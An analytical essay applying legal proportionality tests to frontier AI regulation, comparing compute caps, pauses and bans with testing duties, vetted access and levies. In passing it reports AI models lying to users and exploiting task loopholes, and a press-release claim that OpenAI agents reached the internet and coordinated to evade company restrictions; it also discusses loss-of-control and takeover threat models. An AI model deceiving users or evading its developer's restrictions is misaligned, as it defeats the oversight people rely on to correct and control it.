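# Choosing between blunt and targeted regulation of frontier AI under proportionality tests

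## What a proportionality test asks and which measures it compares

Proportionality is a legal principle that limits how far a government may restrict people's freedom for the sake of a public good. The government must have a legitimate aim, and its measure must contribute to that aim. The measure fails if a milder one would serve the aim equally well, or if its burden is excessive relative to its benefit. European courts have applied tests of this kind to rules on pharmacies, farm hormones and cheap alcohol, and Canadian courts apply a similar test to laws that limit constitutional rights.

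Frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, raises the same kind of question. A government that fears misuse of such a model can forbid its release, require its developer to test and secure it, or make the risky conduct expensive. Governments in the United States are already making this choice. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on criteria it had not specified, while three states had passed statutes on developers' safety frameworks and Congress was considering many measures.

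Policy papers often use "proportionate" in a looser sense. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes regulation as proportionate when a company's obligations match the risk and the company has the resources to comply. Under the legal test, a court also asks whether a measure the government did not choose would have achieved the same aim with less burden on the people restricted.

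### Where the test comes from

*The Principle of Proportionality as a Legal Tool* (Galetta, 2021) traces the doctrine to German police law around 1800. Prussian administrative courts used an early form of it to check police discretion, and the lawyer Fritz Fleiner later gave it its best-known formula, that the police must not shoot sparrows with cannons. Since the Federal Constitutional Court's 1958 judgment on pharmacies, German courts have applied the tests of suitability, necessity and balancing (also called "proportionality in the strict sense") in that order. The European Court of Justice adopted the principle from German law in the 1950s and 1960s, and it is now in the Treaty on European Union and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

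Canada's Supreme Court set out its own version in *R. v. Oakes* in 1986. American courts have no single test called proportionality, but they ask similar questions. Under strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard, a law must serve a compelling interest, fit that interest closely ("narrow tailoring") and use the least restrictive means. How strictly judges apply each part of these tests varies considerably by country and subject.

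### The steps in order

Before it can compare measures, a court has to know what the government wants to achieve. Remien's *Principle of Proportionality* (2012) treats the legitimate aim as a question that comes before the test proper, while under *Oakes* it is a formal first stage and the aim must be "pressing and substantial". The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the Canadian case law, adds that the aim must be specific and must not simply restate the chosen means. If a statute declared that its purpose was to keep training runs below a certain amount of computation, only a cap on computation could serve that purpose, and the rest of the test would be a formality. If the purpose were instead to make it less likely that criminals use a model to break into hospital networks, several measures could serve it, and the court could compare them.

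The suitability test is easy to pass. German courts accept a measure if it can promote the goal, judging by what the government could reasonably have predicted when it acted. A Canadian government need only show that it is reasonable to suppose the measure may help. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), whose two first authors work at the EU's AI Office, sets out a more demanding version. The authorities must implement the measure consistently and systematically, and it must reach some minimum level of effectiveness. Remien gives an example of a measure that failed for inconsistency, a minimum-capital rule that a state imposed on companies registered abroad but headquartered domestically. The European Court of Justice found the rule unsuitable for protecting creditors because the state demanded nothing similar of genuinely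 foreign companies. A release ban that spared equally dangerous models for no good reason would be open to the same objection.

Most of the analysis happens at the necessity step, where the court asks whether another measure would achieve the same goal while restricting the freedom at stake less. The answer depends heavily on how strictly the court reads "same". Galetta explains that in Germany an alternative counts only if it achieves the goal with the same "intensity", which courts judge on concrete facts. She cites a Munich administrative court that declined to decide in the abstract whether operating conditions could replace an outright ban on an activity. Canadian courts are less strict. The government need not accept a less effective option, but an alternative can count without matching the chosen measure exactly, as long as it achieves the objective "in a real and substantial manner".

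The European Court of Justice has often found that a duty to inform would have made a prohibition unnecessary. Under its judgment on Germany's beer purity law, a state that wants to reserve a product name for goods of a certain quality may have to require a label instead. But the court upheld a ban in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), known as *Fedesa*. Drug manufacturers and others had challenged a European ban on giving five hormones to farm animals, arguing that information and advice would calm consumers just as well. The court answered that the Council, which had passed the ban, also wanted to remove the trade barriers and distortions of competition caused by differing national rules, and was entitled to think that labels would not achieve this. Labels were therefore not a true alternative to the ban, because they would have served only one of its aims.

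In the last stage, balancing, the court weighs a measure's burden against its benefit and may strike the measure down even if it is suitable and necessary. In Canadian law, this is the only stage that takes full account of how badly a measure hurts the people it affects, since the earlier stages all start from the law's purpose. In practice, balancing rarely decides a case. The Department of Justice Canada knows of only one Supreme Court case, *R. v. K.R.J.*, in which a measure passed every earlier stage and failed this one. Remien likewise finds that balancing plays a marginal role in the European Court of Justice's case law. In *Fedesa*, that court addressed it in one sentence, holding that the objectives were important enough to justify even substantial losses for some traders. A measure that passes the necessity stage is therefore usually upheld.

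### Caps, duties and prices

The measures that governments might compare for frontier AI fall into three families.

A cap can limit the computation used to train a model, what the model is able to do, its deployment (whether, to whom or in what volume a company may offer it), or the developer's use of it inside its own company. A targeted duty leaves the activity lawful but attaches an obligation to a specified risk or actor, such as testing for a dangerous capability, reporting incidents, guarding the model against theft or vetting users. Market instruments work through prices or financial exposure and include taxes, tradable permits, liability rules and insurance requirements.

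A compute threshold is an amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which some rule applies. That rule need not be a compute cap, which forbids training larger models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10^26, but neither prohibited training above those amounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that such thresholds prescribe what developers must do as capability rises but barely address who downstream may obtain the capability. It proposes tiers of access to fill this gap. Tiered access has features of both blunt and targeted regulation, because it acts as a cap for the people it excludes and requires the company that runs it to vet users.

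Licensing is another hybrid. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, and the compute threshold would rise over time. The paper presents this as targeted and light because only a few companies can carry out such training runs, and only once or twice a year. That description seems fair for a company that accepts oversight, but one that refuses would face a ban on training these systems.

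The proportionality test also applies to market instruments, though they look gentler than either. In *Schräder*, a 1989 judgment that Remien quotes, the European Court of Justice applied the same three requirements to financial charges on businesses. A charge can also amount to a ban for anyone who cannot pay it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) works through a small case of this, a limit on AI-generated submissions to institutions that have to review them. Under its scheme, applicants wait longer the more reviewing capacity their submission uses, much as a congestion charge rises with traffic. A submission at eight times the threshold would wait sixteen hours. The paper therefore adds a maximum wait and hardship provisions, and it favors caps, in the form of quotas or lotteries, where the load would still exceed capacity.

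### What makes a measure blunt

A blunt measure restricts a whole class of models, developers or users, regardless of the risk each one poses. Few proposals are entirely blunt or entirely targeted, because a measure can be broad in one respect and narrow in another.

| Dimension | Towards the blunt end | Towards the targeted end |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule covers | Every developer above a compute threshold | Developers whose models show a specified dangerous capability |
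| Which conduct | Training, internal use and release alike | Public release of a single function |
| How long | No end date | Lapses unless the legislature renews it |
| Exceptions | None | Access for vetted security researchers |

Most of the debate has been about which developers and models a regulation should cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes four ways to set a threshold: by features of the developer such as its number of employees, by the cost of building the model, by the model's performance on tests, or by its impact, such as the number of commercial users who depend on it. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used cost, with a threshold of $100 million in training expense. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that statutes cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Because risk varies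 continuously, any threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

A short duration can lessen the burden of an otherwise broad measure. A sixty-day hold on all new frontier models covers every developer, but it burdens each one far less than a permanent ban on one product might burden its maker. Updating rules can have a similar effect. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient, whereas California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, requires only an annual reassessment.

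Exceptions add costs because someone must police them. In *Fedesa*, the Council told the court that authorising some hormones and not others would require costly controls with no guarantee that they would work, and nobody contradicted it. A rule that closed a model to the public but opened it to approved researchers could have the same problem if those researchers leaked their access.

### An invented example

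Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. If it were released without restriction, the expected harm would be 100 units, which is the sum of each possible attack's damage multiplied by its probability. All figures in this example are invented. The government has three options.

| Measure | Harm removed | Cost | Cost per unit of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment cap | 90 | 60 | 0.67 |
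| Vetted access with testing | 85 | 15 | 0.18 |
| Levy on use | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |

If the aim is to remove 80 units, the cap fails the necessity step because vetted access also achieves that aim at a quarter of the cost. The levy costs even less, but it removes only 40 units, so it is not an alternative. Vetted access then passes the balancing step easily, with 85 units of benefit against 15 of cost.

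If the aim is to remove 90 units of harm, the same facts give a different answer. Vetted access falls five units short and only the cap reaches the target, so the cap is necessary. The outcome then depends on what the court compares at the balancing stage. Taken as a whole, the cap removes 90 units of harm for 60 units of cost, which looks acceptable. Compared with vetted access, it removes 5 more units of harm for 45 more units of cost, or nine units of cost for each extra unit of harm removed. The Canadian formula, under which a law's good effects must outweigh its bad ones, is most naturally read as a comparison of totals. But the incremental comparison is more informative, since the government would give up only five units of protection by choosing vetted access.

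A low target can also produce odd results. With a target of 40, the levy is enough, so vetted access fails the necessity step even though it would remove 45 more units of harm for 5 more units of cost. The necessity step takes the target as given and identifies the lowest-cost way to reach it, without considering whether a slightly higher target would be worth the extra cost.

The cap could fail the test even at an aim of 90, for two reasons. First, "equally well" can be read loosely. A court that followed the Canadian wording might decide that removing 85 units achieves an aim of 90 in a real and substantial manner, and estimates of harm from AI are so rough that it could be hard to show that 85 and 90 differ at all. Second, measures can be combined. If the levy removed 40 percent of the harm that vetted access left, the two together would remove 91 units at a cost of about 25, and the cap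 would fail.

Mougan and colleagues describe the same structure for a real regulatory choice, namely which tests the EU should require developers to run on their models. They define a test as necessary "for a given level of effectiveness" if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. As an example, they compare three ways of measuring whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the vulnerable code, so failure is reassuring but success proves little. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to be the most expensive. None of the three can be replaced by another that is at least as informative and less burdensome, so the necessity step eliminates none of them. Choosing among them requires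 balancing, which they call a scientifically grounded normative judgment. They suggest that a regulator could start with the cheap test and require the expensive ones only if signs of higher risk appear.

### Who sets the level of protection

The level of protection that the government chooses thus largely decides the necessity step, and a case about alcohol shows how much freedom there is in describing that level. In the UK Supreme Court's *Scotch Whisky Association and others v The Lord Advocate and another* (2017), drinks producers challenged a Scottish law that set a minimum price, planned at 50 pence, for each unit of alcohol. They argued that a higher tax would protect health just as well and interfere less with trade inside the EU. The court assumed that a tax would interfere less. A University of Sheffield modelling study before the court estimated that the minimum price would eventually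 prevent 117 deaths a year among hazardous and harmful drinkers, and that a 28 percent rise in alcohol taxes would prevent the same number.

The judges read the aim more narrowly than preventing 117 deaths. Scotland wanted to reduce the harm from cheap alcohol, above all among heavy drinkers in poverty, not to cut consumption as far as possible whatever the consequences. A tax would have burdened everyone. In the Sheffield model, it would have cost a moderate drinker £17 a year, against £2 under the minimum price, while doing less for harmful drinkers in poverty. The tax was therefore not an equally effective way to achieve the narrower aim, and the court unanimously upheld the law. If the aim had been to prevent 117 deaths, the tax would have been equally effective and milder, and the minimum price might well have failed the test.

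The case also shows that a blunt measure can be less restrictive than a targeted one. The tax was the broader measure, but it interfered less with free trade between member states, which was the interest EU law protected. In AI policy, an order to withdraw one company's model would be far more restrictive than a small levy on all frontier computation, even though it would apply to only one company. Whoever applies the test has to specify whether they are measuring limits on the freedom of developers, of their customers or of researchers who need access.

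Courts usually let the political branches choose the level of protection. The UK Supreme Court held that judges should not second-guess the value a legislature puts on health, and doubted that any court should strike down a measure because the deaths avoided did not "merit" the disruption to the market. It described health and market impact as essentially incomparable values, which suggests that the invented example is too tidy in measuring both in common units. Regan (2007), in *The Meaning of 'Necessary' in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV*, found that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body takes a similar approach. It recites a balancing test, but in every case it has also affirmed that members choose their own level of protection, and it has decided every case on that principle. Regan argues that the balancing test is logically inconsistent with that principle. The example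 supports him, because a court that struck down the cap at the balancing step would be requiring a legislature that had chosen 90 to accept 85.

A government still cannot win every case by announcing a very high aim. It must support its choice with evidence, although the European Court of Justice does not require proof that no other conceivable measure would work. An alternative should also have to match only what the chosen measure achieves. If a legislature declares an aim of 99 and its cap removes 90, it should not be able to reject an alternative that removes 91 for falling short of 99. A government also cannot change its purpose at will once the case begins. Canadian courts tolerate a shift in emphasis over time but not a new purpose, and the Scottish government could rely on later research because the narrower aim fell within its original one.

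Hardly anyone has stated a level of protection for frontier AI in a form that a court could use. A compute threshold determines which developers have duties, but not how much risk may remain once they have fulfilled them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written capability thresholds into their safety frameworks, but each company chose its thresholds for itself. If ARI is right that the US administration has been holding back models on unspecified criteria, a judge reviewing one of those decisions could not begin the necessity step, because there would be no stated level of protection that alternatives such as vetted access or a levy would have to meet.

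## The case for caps, pauses and bans

Those who come closest to stating a level of protection want nobody to build the most advanced AI for now. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable and say many experts put the risk from future AI at about that level. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

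Scher and colleagues start from how developers make these systems. Developers train a model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Afterwards, no one can say with any certainty why the model made a particular choice, or give it a chosen goal by editing the weights. Developers have tried to stop current models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks, but have not fully succeeded. Scher and colleagues expect harder versions of this problem in systems capable of overpowering people, where a developer who got it wrong could not try again. They accept that bans are usually a poor way to handle a dangerous technology but make an exception for ASI. They add that governments already demand strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

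In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had hacked into other companies. It says that in one incident, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause scaling or delay deployment if its technology outran its safeguards, and later statements by Meta and OpenAI that they would halt development in similar circumstances. According to the sponsors, a statutory pause would hold the companies to these promises.

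### Why milder measures might not be enough

Scher and colleagues describe their measures as proportionate to the risks and defend them with a necessity argument. They think no milder measure would achieve the aim of keeping the chance of an irreversible catastrophe very low.

Irreversibility matters because it removes the chance to learn from mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator tests every new model and blocks 95 percent of those that would cause a catastrophe. If developers submit ten such models over the years, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The regulator could tighten its tests after the first miss if the harm were repairable, but not if it were extinction. Caps can fail too. If a secret project had a 5 percent chance each year of building such a model despite a cap, the risk over ten years would also be about 40 percent.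 Irreversibility makes errors far worse under either policy, so it favors a cap only if the cap is less likely than the tests to let a catastrophic model through. Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict how well their own enforcement would work.

They distrust tests because nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a similar point in a November essay, which Common Dreams reported. They were responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had proposed independent testing and a possible waiting period instead of a pause. Westover and Sheffield think case-by-case approval is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine a model's future dangers. They think companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

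Poor measurement is also a reason not to wait for visible danger before pausing. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train its successors, and that controls on running models are more invasive. Waiting also lets more chips spread to more places. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument against relying on defenses instead of a pause. Some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against. Even where defense eventually wins, attackers may have capable AI before defenders have secured their systems.

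The final argument is that a bright line is easier to verify than a judgment about safety. The physicist Anthony Aguirre develops it in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but the chips that train advanced AI are scarce, expensive and very hard to make, and an auditor can count the operations they perform. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, adds that a uniform limit on computation is harder to abuse. A government could not easily use it to punish a company it disliked, and a bribed official who ignored a violation would be easier to catch. Bias is much harder to prove when an assessor has to judge whether a company is safe.

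These advantages are real, but a cap that is easy to verify can still limit the wrong thing. Aguirre himself calls a compute limit a somewhat blunt tool, since computation is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. The AI Futures Project would prefer to regulate risk directly, through outside assessors, and recommends compute limits largely because competent assessment will take time to set up. On that view, caps are necessary only until those assessors are in place.

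### Four proposals

Drafts of a global cap go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. Current proposals differ greatly in what they limit and how much.

| Proposal | What it limits | Level | What stays free | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI authors' draft agreement | Training, unmonitored chips and research towards ASI | No training above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Smaller training runs, use of existing models, safe narrow applications | When the danger has passed, possibly after decades |
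| Aguirre's hard limits | Computation behind a model's output, and the speed at which it runs | 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP per second | Systems below both limits, with reporting from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second | No date; levels adjustable |
| AI Futures Project's US options | Computation or AI models used to advance capabilities | At least 70% of computation for customers and 25% for safety research; or only models at least nine months old in AI research | Service to customers | No date; meant to give way to an international agreement |
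| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence and, temporarily, advanced AI | 10^25 operations for the pause | Smaller systems and most models already released | The ban never; the pause when a new department is staffed and has set rules |

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep outside a monitored facility more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would first use export controls and sanctions against outsiders and violators, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The agreement would also limit training computation to a level low enough to rule out new models on the scale of some released by 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's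 gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a conservative limit because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins and they think setting it too high would do massive harm.

Aguirre's limit on total computation is a thousand times higher, and he adds a limit on speed. A system running at his maximum speed would perform 10^27 operations in about 116 days. He would enforce the limits partly through security features in the chips. A chip could block connections to unapproved chips, or stop after a set amount of computation until a regulator renewed its permission, so the regulator could switch a model off by withholding permission. Aguirre intends these limits as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and he relies on liability and licensing for systems below that level.

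The AI Futures Project first considers what the US government could do alone. Its simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would spend all their computation on running existing models for outside customers. A milder version would reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. The group would begin with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

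As an alternative to these shares, a rule could let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would restrict companies more the faster AI improved. If models changed little in nine months, it would burden companies little, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose it.

The AI Futures group's preferred long-term regime is a maximum level of risk, for example roughly a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. The group calls this threshold enormously high, and notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent monthly risk would together reach about 40 percent after seventeen months. The group's illustrative estimate is that a race at full speed would carry a 75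 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The MIRI team would reject a 40 percent risk outright. The two groups differ largely because of what they assume governments can do. AI Futures estimates what the United States might achieve if other countries did not regulate adequately, while the MIRI agreement covers the world.

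### The superintelligence ban bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version, H.R. 10538, defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same number to trigger extra duties rather than a pause. Under the bill, the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adjust through further training) an advanced system, or deploy one that was still unreleased.

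After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). They would also have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). The department could order companies to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Both versions went to committee.

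The definition of superintelligence changed before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That definition might have included models people already use for everyday work. Their later release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

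The new wording is narrower but does not settle how to count domains, or whether a system must beat an average person or the best expert. The bill also restricts systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to deceive humans. If current models already lie to their users, as Scher and colleagues say, a literal reading would cover many of them. With prison sentences attached, developers would need to know in advance whether the rules covered them, which they could determine from the 10^25 threshold but not from the definitions.

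### Limits on development and limits on deployment

A development cap prevents a capability from being created, so it can address dangers that arise inside a company, such as a system escaping its developer's control, a thief copying the weights, or a laboratory using its own model to build a stronger one. A deployment cap that covers only release to customers addresses none of these. It can stop a criminal from using a new model to plan an attack, but the developer can still keep and study the model. Aguirre doubts that companies would leave such a model unused for long, since they will want to use what they have paid for. Someone may also leak or steal it.

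A government that worried only about misuse by customers would struggle to defend a training cap, since a limit on release would serve the same aim and restrict less. If the government also worried about loss of control in the laboratory, a limit on release would not be an alternative, because it would not serve both aims. Labels were no alternative to the hormone ban in *Fedesa* for the same reason.

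The two kinds of limit in the US pacing options would have different effects. The 70 percent rule would slow the development of stronger models by pushing companies to serve more customers. It might reduce the risk of losing control, but it would not stop people from misusing the models already on sale, and the extra capacity could make misuse cheaper. The AI Futures Project expects that, as a side effect, the nine-month rule would probably lead companies to release models to the public before using them in their own AI research, which would give society more time to respond.

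### Harmless uses

Amodei objects to a pause partly on the grounds that AI brings great benefits, and supporters of caps concede that caps would mean giving up some of them. Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to cost industry and financial markets money, end the US lead in AI and create surveillance powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that people would keep existing models and that the agreement would explicitly exempt developers of narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They also consider the present course more dangerous for freedom, since whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might hold unrivaled power.

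Still, their chip rule would reach well beyond frontier developers. A university with 20 of these chips would have to move them into a monitored facility even if it used them only for climate research. Proponents can defend this by arguing that a secret project could build its computer from many small clusters, but they would have to show that a higher limit would make such projects appreciably easier to hide.

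As The Standard describes the bill's pause, a developer who found that a released model was helping people make weapons could not retrain it to refuse. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the pause would begin before the department was running. An exception for safety repairs would restrict developers less and protect the public better, so without one this part of the pause ought to fail the necessity step.

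The 70 percent rule is gentler because it lets companies keep earning revenue from existing models. A government could also reduce the cost of a cap by letting companies trade allowances.

### Better algorithms and self-improving systems

A fixed limit on computation grows weaker as developers learn to do more with each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP four years from now would be as capable as one trained with 8 × 10^25 today. To hold the permitted capability constant over those four years, the coalition would have to cut its limit by a factor of 81, almost to the level at which the agreement now begins monitoring. The thousandfold gap between the MIRI proposal's limit and Aguirre's equals a little over six years of such progress.

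Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven on its own. If the requirement kept falling for long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore propose restricting research on better algorithms as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and the coalition would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

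This answer is consistent, but it gives up part of the bright-line argument. Inspectors can enforce a cap by counting chips and operations, but to enforce a research ban they must decide whether an idea about statistics or software brings superintelligence closer, a kind of judgment the cap was supposed to avoid. The burden also shifts from a few companies to individual scientists. A computation cap alone would be milder but would weaken every year, so a government would have to justify the cap and the research ban together.

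Self-improving systems make it harder to say what a limit applies to. If one model writes the training data for the next, a regulator has to decide whether the computation used to produce the data counts towards the second model's total. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could stockpile generated data during a pause for later training, and that under the 70 percent rule they could have a customer generate the data and sell it back. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data.

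Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar considers the bill's application to recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves, critical. One of the bill's warning signs is a system's ability to modify its own functions. Taken literally, this could describe an agent that edits its own instructions or saves notes for later. The nine-month rule avoids defining self-improvement because it depends only on a model's age and whether a company is using it for AI research. Auditors would still have to identify AI research, and a model that learned continuously would have no clear date when its training finished.

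### Development abroad

If a cap in one country moves development to another, people lose the benefits but still face much of the danger. President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States must win, and Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Supporters of caps agree that this is a problem but differ on how serious it is. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and they conclude that only a global agreement would be enough.

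The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about the United States pausing alone. It puts the US lead at four to eight months but expects China to need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers learn much from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), so a US pause would leave them less to copy or steal. American companies also cannot yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing ahead might give China superhuman AI soon after the United States had it. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again.

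A year's delay would be enough for a domestic cap to pass the suitability step if the government claimed only to be reducing the risk. If it claimed to be preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world, a cap that left foreign laboratories free would look much less suitable. But the modest claim makes the cap harder to defend at the necessity step, because if the cap gains only a year, better security and slower internal use of new models might gain nearly as much with a lighter burden.

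Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill partly addresses this objection by directing the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls. Aguirre's approach depends less on where a developer is based, because restrictions built into a chip apply wherever it is used, and a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. But his approach would do little about chips that countries already own or learn to make themselves.

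### Adjustment and expiry

Proponents also answer these objections by making the limits adjustable. Aguirre would let governments change his numbers as hardware and algorithms improved, and the AI Futures Project would change the required shares of computation after measuring how fast models were advancing. Adjustment can keep a cap from becoming useless or needlessly strict, but it also restores some of the discretion that a bright line removes. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column, warns that a cabinet department with power over which systems may proceed could become politicized. A formula written into the law, such as a yearly cut tied to measured progress in algorithms, would leave less room for politicization than a secretary's annual decision.

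A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The bill's pause instead ends once the department is fully staffed and has made its rules. A president who opposed the department could leave posts empty, or a Congress that disliked it could refuse to fund it. Either would prolong the pause without anyone having judged it still necessary. Sanders had used a similar design in March, in the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), whose moratorium would have lasted until Congress passed AI legislation.

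Scher and colleagues would also tie the end of the halt to conditions, such as a record over several years of solving problems in AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend) and strong controls on misuse. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but fear it would be too short. If politicians fail to act, a sunset clause lets development resume, which is the outcome Scher and colleagues most want to avoid. Their agreement would instead continue the halt, and everyone who could have benefited from safe progress would lose out during the delay. A fixed term with a scheduled review would restrict less, but it would protect as well only if legislators could be relied on to renew it when the danger remained.

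The case for strict limits also depends on when they would begin. The AI Futures Project is confident in aggressive limits only from roughly the point when companies would rather lay off all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think aggressive limits today would clearly help, while others expect little or no benefit. All support moderate trials now, especially a rule reserving 5 to 20 percent of computation for safety research. If people this worried about AI cannot agree that a strict cap is needed yet, a government would find it hard to show that milder measures would be inadequate in the meantime.

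## The case for targeted duties on frontier developers

Several milder measures are already law. Since August 2025, the EU has required companies that sell the most advanced general-purpose models there to evaluate them for systemic risks. California followed in January 2026 with a statute on safety frameworks and incident reports, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Connecticut also adopted rules for frontier developers in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

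Supporters think that testing, risk planning, incident reporting, security and user vetting can prevent most of the harm governments fear, at a small fraction of the cost of a cap. A cap stops harmless work along with dangerous work, whereas a duty to test a model delays its release for long only if the test finds a problem. The cost also falls on few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

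Those firms already do some of this work. In the findings that open SB 53, the California legislature acknowledges that the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, but says that not all of them reported enough to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale biological or cyber attacks. A legal duty to test would require little new work from those three and force the other four to catch up. It would also add little protection against risks from the three, except that they could not quietly stop testing.

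Uncertainty about the technology is another reason to start with duties. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the same problem as a dilemma about evidence, since acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and gives officials some means of checking. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise presents structured transparency as a way to build the evidence for later rules. This reasoning works for harms that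 people can survive and learn from, but it does not answer Scher and colleagues, who fear a first failure that nobody could correct.

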